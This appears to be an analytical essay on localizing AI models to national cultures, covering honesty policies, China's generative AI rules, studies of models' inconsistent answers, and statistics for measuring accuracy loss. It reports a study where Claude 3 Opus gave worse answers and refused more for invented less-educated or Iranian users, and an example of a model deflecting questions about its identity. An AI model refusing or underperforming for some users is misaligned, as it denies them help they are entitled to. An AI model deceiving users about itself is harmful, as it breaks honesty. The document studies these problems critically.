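Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should also give balanced information on contested political questions and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Companies that build on Claude can change some of these defaults. For localization, the constitution differs from OpenAI's 2025 Spec mainly on honesty. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, and a company's instructions can restrict what Claude discusses but can't direct it to deceive users against their interests. OpenAI's Spec makes honesty a default that explicit instructions can override. In one example, a developer tells a bot to deflect when users ask which model it runs on, and the model complies. Mowshowitz describes a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis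 on character and virtue. Anthropic's published text should be the greater obstacle to a government trying to write a false claim into a local version, though neither document guarantees how a model will behave.

China has gone furthest in making national values a legal requirement. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. The article that sets out these rules also requires providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their models' output, but it does not specify which duty comes first when a true statement is politically unacceptable.

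A Chinese standards committee turned these duties into tests in a technical document published in February 2024. Providers need one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They need another set of at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model can't pass by avoiding politics, so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers.

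The Kashmir question shows how far this is from OpenAI's policy. China controls Aksai Chin, a high plateau that India claims as part of Ladakh. OpenAI's rules require a consumer version to give both facts everywhere. A Chinese service that called China's claim disputable could break the rule on national unity. The Measures also contain no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to tell users in each answer what is missing.

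Some evidence suggests that such rules affect answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. The two groups of models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation.

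### Whether facts already change with the user

A model can give different facts to different people without being asked to. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch tested this with disputed territories in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2024). They collected 251 territories and wrote a multiple-choice question about each in the languages of the countries that claim it, using 49 languages in total. A question about the Spratly Islands, for example, appeared in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, with the claimants as the options. The models often gave different answers in different languages, whereas a person who speaks those languages would normally give the same answer in each. Changing the instructions could increase or reduce the inconsistency.

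The forced choice may make the result look more serious than it is. When sovereignty is disputed, no single country is the correct answer, and a model that could write freely might explain the dispute in every language. The tested models are also old now. But a model that names a different owner in each language has changed the substance of its answer because of the language alone, which OpenAI's policy rules out.

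In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara varied the user's identity instead of the language. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B questions from a science exam and from TruthfulQA, each preceded by a short description of an invented user. The descriptions varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin (the United States, Iran or China). Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse on both tests when the user came from Iran. It refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions without a description.

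These questions had nothing to do with Iranian values. The researchers had not asked for any cultural adaptation, and the invented users got worse information without gaining anything. All three models have since been replaced, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The experiment is easy to repeat, and any developer who lets a model adapt to nationality has good reason to do so.

Nobody chose the difference between English and Chinese in the depression study mentioned earlier, either. A rule against changing facts in official local versions covers only part of the problem, because language and nationality can also affect the facts the global version gives.

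### The case for local control

Both United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 begin with the right of peoples to decide their political status and pursue their own cultural development. Supporters of local control can argue that this right means little if a few foreign companies decide how a nation's AI assistants discuss family, religion and history. Parliaments and courts set limits on broadcasters and schoolbooks, and many people accept those limits as legitimate even when they dislike them.

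Their second argument is that the defaults aren't neutral. Most untuned models lean towards self-expression values, and the raters and reward models behind them have their own leanings. Even under a rule of balance, someone has to decide how much weight each view gets. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but acceptance depends on whom one counts. Almost everyone in Pakistan may accept one account of Kashmir and almost everyone in India another, and a model that relies on English-language sources will follow neither.

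The American Anthropological Association raised a similar objection in 1947, when the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The association asked how such a declaration could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. In 1999, however, it adopted its own declaration in support of human rights.

A defender of common standards can accept that the defaults are biased and still reject the remedy. The measured bias is mostly in values, such as how a model weighs obedience against independence. That is a reason for developers to consult more people about those values, but it doesn't justify letting a government decide what happened at a protest. If too many of the sources are in English, developers can add reliable Urdu and Hindi sources to the evidence that every version of the model uses.

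### The case for common facts and rights

Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". People who disagree with their government depend on this right most, and a model tuned to official values serves them worst. A Kashmiri who wants independence from both India and Pakistan would find little support in either country's version. A gay student in a country that bans discussion of homosexuality needs accurate information more than a tourist who can ask the same question at home.

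Facts are also less useful when assistants state them differently in different countries. Indian and Pakistani negotiators can disagree about who should govern a valley while agreeing on where the troops are. If each side's assistant gave a different location, the negotiators would have to settle that before discussing anything else. The same applies to doctors comparing cases and to voters reading about a foreign war.

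The best reply is that international consensus can be wrong, and local knowledge can be right before outsiders accept it. Artemisinin, now a standard treatment for malaria, comes from sweet wormwood, a plant that Chinese medical texts recommended for fevers centuries ago. Tu Youyou's team followed up on one of those texts in the 1970s, and Tu later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the drug. A model that treated everything outside Western textbooks as superstition would have dismissed the remedy.

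But the artemisinin example supports a common standard of evidence more than separate local facts. The drug cures malaria in Oslo as well as in Beijing, and researchers established this by testing it. Many other traditional remedies have failed similar tests. A model can take a local claim seriously by describing its origin and the evidence for it, but it should tell every user the same thing about whether the remedy works.

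### Who may speak for a culture

Arguments for local values depend on somebody being able to state what those values are, and governments usually offer to do so. Governments have a legal right to make laws, but they also have an interest in how a model describes them, and a preference for favourable coverage of a monarchy isn't obviously a cultural value. In 1993, Asian governments meeting in Bangkok argued that human rights had to take account of regional differences in history, culture and religion. The economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia's traditions are too varied to sum up in this way, and that they include long-standing arguments for tolerance and freedom. He thought authoritarian leaders who claimed to defend Asian culture were choosing the parts that suited them.

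Surveys avoid this problem by asking the population, and they are harder for a ministry to manipulate, at least where people feel free to answer. But surveys only record opinions. Kenyans' survey answers about wife-beating, for example, do not justify making an assistant more tolerant of violence. The women it affects are Kenyan too. Small panels of native speakers, like the one that judged the Arabic answers in *CARE*, may reflect only a few people's views.

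It seems more reasonable to give different people authority over different parts of an answer. Native speakers are the best judges of dialect and manners. Nobody has the standing to settle contested moral questions for everyone else, so a model can describe the range of local views, including those of minorities. A legislature can require a model to omit information, but it has no authority to hide the omission or make a false statement true. For factual claims, the evidence matters more than the source's nationality.

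This division leaves room for individual choice. Under OpenAI's current Spec, a user in Srinagar can ask the model to argue the Indian case, the Pakistani case or the case for independence. Supporters of local control could object that this treats culture as a personal preference, when many communities regard matters such as blasphemy as everyone's concern. That objection has some force for a model that speaks publicly on a community's behalf, but it is weaker for a private conversation, where the person asking is also a member of the culture.

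## How to measure the trade-off

After deciding what a local version may change, a developer must measure how much the change reduces accuracy. This requires separate scores for accuracy and cultural alignment. Researchers combine these scores in several ways, each of which can make a result look better or worse than it is.

### Ways to combine the two scores

Dang and colleagues published both scores for their steering experiments on three small models, so their results are a useful test case. The table gives each set-up's accuracy on 1,000 general questions and then its distance from real respondents on the Inglehart–Welzel map, averaged over Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. A shorter distance means better alignment. Bold type marks the Pareto front, explained below.

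| Set-up | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.5%, 2.15 | **73.4%, 3.11** | **60.8%, 3.19** |
| Country named in the prompt | 58.7%, 2.24 | 71.8%, 2.98 | **59.3%, 3.04** |
| Detailed prompt | **59.8%, 2.04** | **71.9%, 2.70** | **56.2%, 1.99** |
| First hybrid method | **57.5%, 1.59** | 70.0%, 0.50 | **53.6%, 1.41** |
| Second hybrid method | 56.7%, 1.60 | **70.4%, 0.48** | 53.0%, 1.49 |

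The simplest measure is the share of accuracy retained, which is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it. Under the second hybrid method, Llama retained 97%, Qwen 96% and Gemma 87%. These figures overstate how much all three models retained, because guessing on four-option questions scores 25%. Gemma would have retained 41% even by guessing every answer. Subtracting 25 points from both scores before dividing lowers Gemma's figure to 78%. The measure also ignores alignment, so a method that changes nothing scores 100%.

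A ratio brings alignment in:

cost = (A₀ − A₁) / (d₀ − d₁)

A₀ and A₁ are the accuracy before and after, and d₀ and d₁ are the distances. Under the same method, Llama lost 3.2 points of accuracy for each map unit it gained, between the 1.1 for Qwen and the 4.6 for Gemma given earlier. Llama lost the least accuracy in total but looks worse than Qwen by this measure because it moved much less.

The ratio is unreliable when a model's alignment barely changes. For Denmark, the second hybrid method brought Gemma only 0.04 units closer, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.54. If Gemma's average loss of 7.8 points applied to Denmark too, the ratio would be 195 points lost per unit. It would be 14 at the top of the interval and negative at the bottom. A negative ratio is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a method improved both scores, as Llama's detailed prompt did, or made both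 worse.

The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates, and finding it requires no division. *GTAlign* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which one result dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. For Qwen, the front contains the unmodified model, the detailed prompt and the second hybrid method. A developer can discard the rest without deciding how much alignment is worth. But noise can affect which results are on the front, since Gemma's first hybrid method beats the second by only 0.6 points of accuracy and 0.08 units of alignment. The front can also include results that gain little alignment for the accuracy they lose. Naming the country lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.5 points and improved its alignment by 0.15 units.

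To compare whole fronts, researchers often calculate the area they cover, called the hypervolume. Each result and a reference point, which represents a very bad outcome, form opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. *APEX* (2026) notes that the choice of reference point affects how to interpret the area. In this case, it changes which model has the larger area. With the reference point at a distance of 4 and an accuracy of 25%, Gemma's area is 83.4 and Llama's is 82.9. Raising the reference accuracy to 50% reduces Gemma's area to 18.8 and Llama's to 22.6. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) places the reference point slightly below the worst scores of all the methods compared, so adding one bad method can change every area. A large area may also reflect a strong starting model more than a good tuning method.

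A single weighted score, such as accuracy − e × distance, needs an exchange rate e, the number of accuracy points that one map unit is worth. Qwen's second hybrid method beats the unmodified model if e is above 1.1, but Gemma's first hybrid method does so only if e is above 4.1. At a rate of 2, a developer would steer Qwen and leave Gemma unmodified. Rescaling both scores to 0–100 and weighting them equally also sets an exchange rate, but doesn't state it. If 100 alignment points represent ten map units, each unit is worth ten accuracy points, and if they represent four units, each is worth 25.

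A weighted score of this kind can also miss reasonable compromises. Qwen's detailed prompt is on the front, but it doesn't have the highest weighted score at any exchange rate. The unmodified model scores highest below 1.1, and the second hybrid method does above 1.1. Yet a developer who could accept a loss of two points but not three would want the detailed prompt. It is therefore better to publish both scores for every set-up and plot the front, and to use ratios or weighted scores only with the exchange rate stated.

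### How much of the loss is noise

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of such chance differences. For two independent runs on n questions, with accuracies p₀ and p₁, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

For Gemma under the second hybrid method, p₀ is 0.608 and p₁ is 0.530, so the standard error is 2.2 points. The fall of 7.8 points is about 3.5 standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance. Qwen's fall of 3.0 points is about 1.5 standard errors and Llama's fall of 1.8 points is about 0.8, so either could be due to chance.

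The two runs were not really independent, though, because the model answered the same questions each time. A hard question tends to be hard both before and after steering. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends calculating the difference for each question first and then the standard error of those differences. For right-or-wrong answers this gives

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

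where b is the share of questions that the model got right before and wrong after, and c is the share that went the other way. Suppose steering made Qwen wrong on 5% of the questions and right on another 2%. The net loss is still 3 points, but the standard error is 0.8, and the loss is 3.6 standard errors. If 20% became wrong and 17% became right, the standard error is 1.9 and the loss could easily be chance. The published averages fit both cases, so only the answers to individual questions can settle the matter.

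Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, Qwen's loss would be about 2.1 standard errors and Gemma's about 5. The real noise may be lower, because a model and its steered version should resemble each other more than a typical pair does. Averaging the steered scores over four country personas should reduce the noise further.

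Averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise, because some of it comes from variation in the model's answers. Wang estimates that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison can detect the difference. With pairing and averaging, two to four points are enough. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

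A maths problem translated into ten languages shouldn't be counted as ten independent problems when calculating the standard error. When Miller accounted for the dependence between translations on a multilingual maths test, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### A protocol for one model and one culture

The central comparison should be between a single base model and its tuned version, with the same questions, prompts and software settings.

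The developer also needs a control, which is a copy of the model tuned for the same number of steps on an equal amount of non-cultural text in the same answer format. In an earlier experiment, Choenni and colleagues found that even neutral text can change a model's survey answers, and that the amount of text mattered more than its language or source, so the amounts have to match. The effect of the cultural content is then the difference between the culturally tuned model and the control. The control for steering can be a vector of equal strength on an unrelated subject, and the control for prompting can be a neutral text of equal length.

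Measuring the trade-off requires testing several tuning strengths, because a single one can give a misleading answer. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on two tasks unrelated to culture, its scores on cultural tests hardly changed at a low learning rate but fell at a rate five times higher. A researcher who had tried only one rate could have concluded that such training is harmless or that it is damaging, depending on the rate. Testing several strengths also gives the points for a Pareto front. The developer should choose a strength using one set of questions and report results on another, because picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the result.

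Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores for culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions separately. The steering results combine three equal groups of questions, so Gemma's 7.8-point loss could be an even loss across all three or a 23-point loss in just one. Separate scores require more questions. If tuning switches 7% of answers between right and wrong, each group needs about 2,800 questions for a one-point loss to equal two standard errors.

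Unusable answers need a separate count, because a model that no longer follows the required format can appear to have lost knowledge of the subject. Deleting these answers is risky, because a model that leaves hard questions unanswered would appear to improve. The developer can report accuracy on all questions, the share of unusable answers, and accuracy on the questions that both versions answered. Refusals on value questions also belong in the report. When Dang and colleagues asked Llama survey questions directly, its refusal rate rose from 10% with a short country prompt to 30% with a detailed one.

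An invented example shows how these parts work together. A developer tunes a model for Vietnam at two strengths and gets the following scores, all out of 100 except the unusable answers.

| Version | Agnostic questions | Sensitive questions | Unusable answers | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 70.0 | 66.0 | 1% | 60 |
| Control | 68.5 | 64.5 | 2% | 61 |
| Light cultural tuning | 68.4 | 62.5 | 2% | 68 |
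| Strong cultural tuning | 64.0 | 60.5 | 7% | 70 |

Light tuning lowered the score on culturally agnostic questions by 1.6 points, but the control lost 1.5, so almost none of that loss comes from the cultural content. The extra two points lost on culturally sensitive questions may come from forgetting facts about the United States that matter little in Hanoi. Strong tuning raised alignment by two more points but lowered the agnostic score by another 4.4. Unusable answers rose by five percentage points, and the model would probably have got about two-thirds of those questions right, so formatting problems may explain more than three of the 4.4 points. The developer should fix the format before concluding that stronger tuning damages reasoning.

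Both the accuracy and alignment tests should include open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones. The accuracy tests should include maths problems that require written solutions, instructions with several conditions, and factual questions that need longer answers. The alignment tests should include ordinary requests for advice, because models often select the local norm from a list of options but don't follow it when they write their own answers. Graders should not know which version of the model produced an answer, and people from the target culture should check a sample of any automated grades.

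Variation should be measured separately from average fit, because tuning can improve the fit while making the model's answers more alike. The developer should compare the tuned model's spread of answers within the country, and its differences between countries, with those in the human data and the untuned model. These can be estimated from the model's probabilities or repeated samples, but not from greedy decoding.

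The developer should also test cultures that the tuning did not target and report each group's change separately, since an average can hide a loss like the one the Bielik adapter caused for Chinese personas. A small gap between the best- and worst-served groups doesn't necessarily mean the model serves them well. *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that a model can produce a small gap by ignoring preferences, and similarly, a model that gives every country the same answers may serve them equally badly.

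Finally, the developer has to repeat the training with different random seeds, because resampling the questions doesn't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again. It can vary a lot, as the two mismatched English adapters of Adilazuarda and colleagues showed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, which takes little extra work and compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If the test finds a difference, something is wrong with the measurement.

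When comparing many strengths, countries and seeds, some differences will look significant by chance. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level produce one false positive on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends pairing results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. Dang and colleagues did both for their map distances but gave no error estimates for accuracy.

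### Two attempts at joint evaluation

Two recent benchmarks score models on culture together with other goals. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) presents MisAlign-Profile, which covers safety, general values and culture. Its dataset has 382,424 English prompts in 112 subject areas, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters judges the answers, and an acceptable answer must pass on all three dimensions.

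Naseem and colleagues' headline finding is "12%-34% misalignment trade-offs across dimensions", but they give no formula for this range. The upper end seems to come from the false failure rate, which exceeded 34% for errors about relationships when both values and culture were involved. The range does not measure a loss of accuracy, because the benchmark does not test mathematics or general knowledge.

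A deeper problem with the scoring is that one measure, coverage, as written, rewards the model for violations. Coverage is the share of items labelled unacceptable on which the judge also finds a violation. That makes sense for testing a judge, and the measures were inspired by research on judges, but Naseem and colleagues apply the formula to new answers written by the model under test. A model whose answers all passed would score zero on both coverage and overall alignment.

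The researchers compared two models before and after tuning them separately on safety, value and cultural data. After cultural tuning, the false failure rate of one model, TrinityX, rose from 16.1% to 37.4% on the main set of unacceptable items. This suggests that tuning for one goal can harm the others. However, the experiment had no control tuned on unrelated data, so the harm could come from fine-tuning in general.

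Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, measure whether answers to cultural questions are helpful, harmless and honest. Their 1,500 English questions follow a UNESCO classification of culture, though festivals and markets make up just over half of them and opera has only one. (The dataset is called CulturaX, like the unrelated collection of web text that Sahu and colleagues studied.) Automated judges provide a helpfulness score, the percentage of unsafe answers, and an honesty score that combines truthfulness with informativeness. The published averages match the formula

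average = (helpfulness + honesty − unsafe answers) / 3

A perfect model would score 66.7 rather than 100. CulturePark, a culturally tuned model, scored 49.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 43.5. At least one cultural error, such as a stereotype, appeared in 36.4% of CulturePark's answers and 54.9% of Qwen's.

These results suggest that culturally tuned models can give better answers to cultural questions, but they don't isolate a trade-off, because CulturePark and Qwen are different models and the comparison doesn't show how CulturePark performed before tuning. Averaging the scores also means that ten fewer unsafe answers per hundred can offset a ten-point drop in honesty. Honesty is the closest of the three measures to accuracy, but it covers only questions about culture, so a model could get worse at algebra without its score falling.

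### Who should set the acceptable loss

Statistics can estimate a loss, but someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, and they should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer who has already paid for the tuning has a reason to accept any loss.

The limit also changes what counts as a pass. Qwen's 3.0-point loss was not statistically significant in the unpaired calculation, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about seven, so the result is far from showing that steering is harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which require evidence that a change is acceptably small. If the limit is a two-point loss, the whole interval has to stay within that limit, and a test with too few questions fails because its interval is too wide.

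Teachers and education authorities are better placed than the supplier to decide how much accuracy a school tutoring model may lose, and they should set that limit by subject. Vietnamese pupils may not need the details of American contract law, so a loss of accuracy there could be acceptable in exchange for examples and manners that suit their classrooms. A similar loss in algebra would be much worse, since pupils are the least able to notice a wrong explanation.

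Average accuracy is too lenient a measure for a medical assistant. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) added cultural details to 150 exam questions, and a clinician confirmed that the correct answers stayed the same. One version described a patient as a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city whose symptoms began during evening prayer. When the questions included both the patient's identity and a cultural setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 92.7% to an average of 86.4% across three cultural groups. Adding a neutral sentence about the patient's arrival lowered it only to 90.7%. When the model also had to explain its answer briefly, the loss from the cultural details shrank from 6.2 points to 2.7.

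The sample is small, and the paper's reported p-values look implausible, since they are below 10⁻¹⁴ even where accuracy changed by less than a point. Still, the test is highly relevant to cultural prompting, which adds the same kind of detail on purpose. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri also define a harmful flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. If tuning corrects five diagnoses in a hundred and makes five others wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but five patients who would have got a correct diagnosis now get a wrong one. Clinicians and medical regulators should therefore limit harmful flips, with the strictest limits for dangerous mistakes, and patients from the affected groups should help judge whether the model's manner has improved.

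A researcher simulating a survey may not care if the model scores ten points lower in chemistry, but needs its answers to vary and relate to one another as people's do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between World Values Survey answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models' answers bunched towards the middle of the scale, a fault that comparisons based on correlation don't detect. The study also looked for indirect effects, where one attitude influences an outcome through another. Of seven that were absent from the human data, four were statistically significant in the models' pooled answers.

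The researchers who will rely on the simulator should therefore set limits for its spread, correlations and false findings, and test its output against real respondents' answers. The people it simulates also have a stake, especially if a government plans to use the results instead of asking them.
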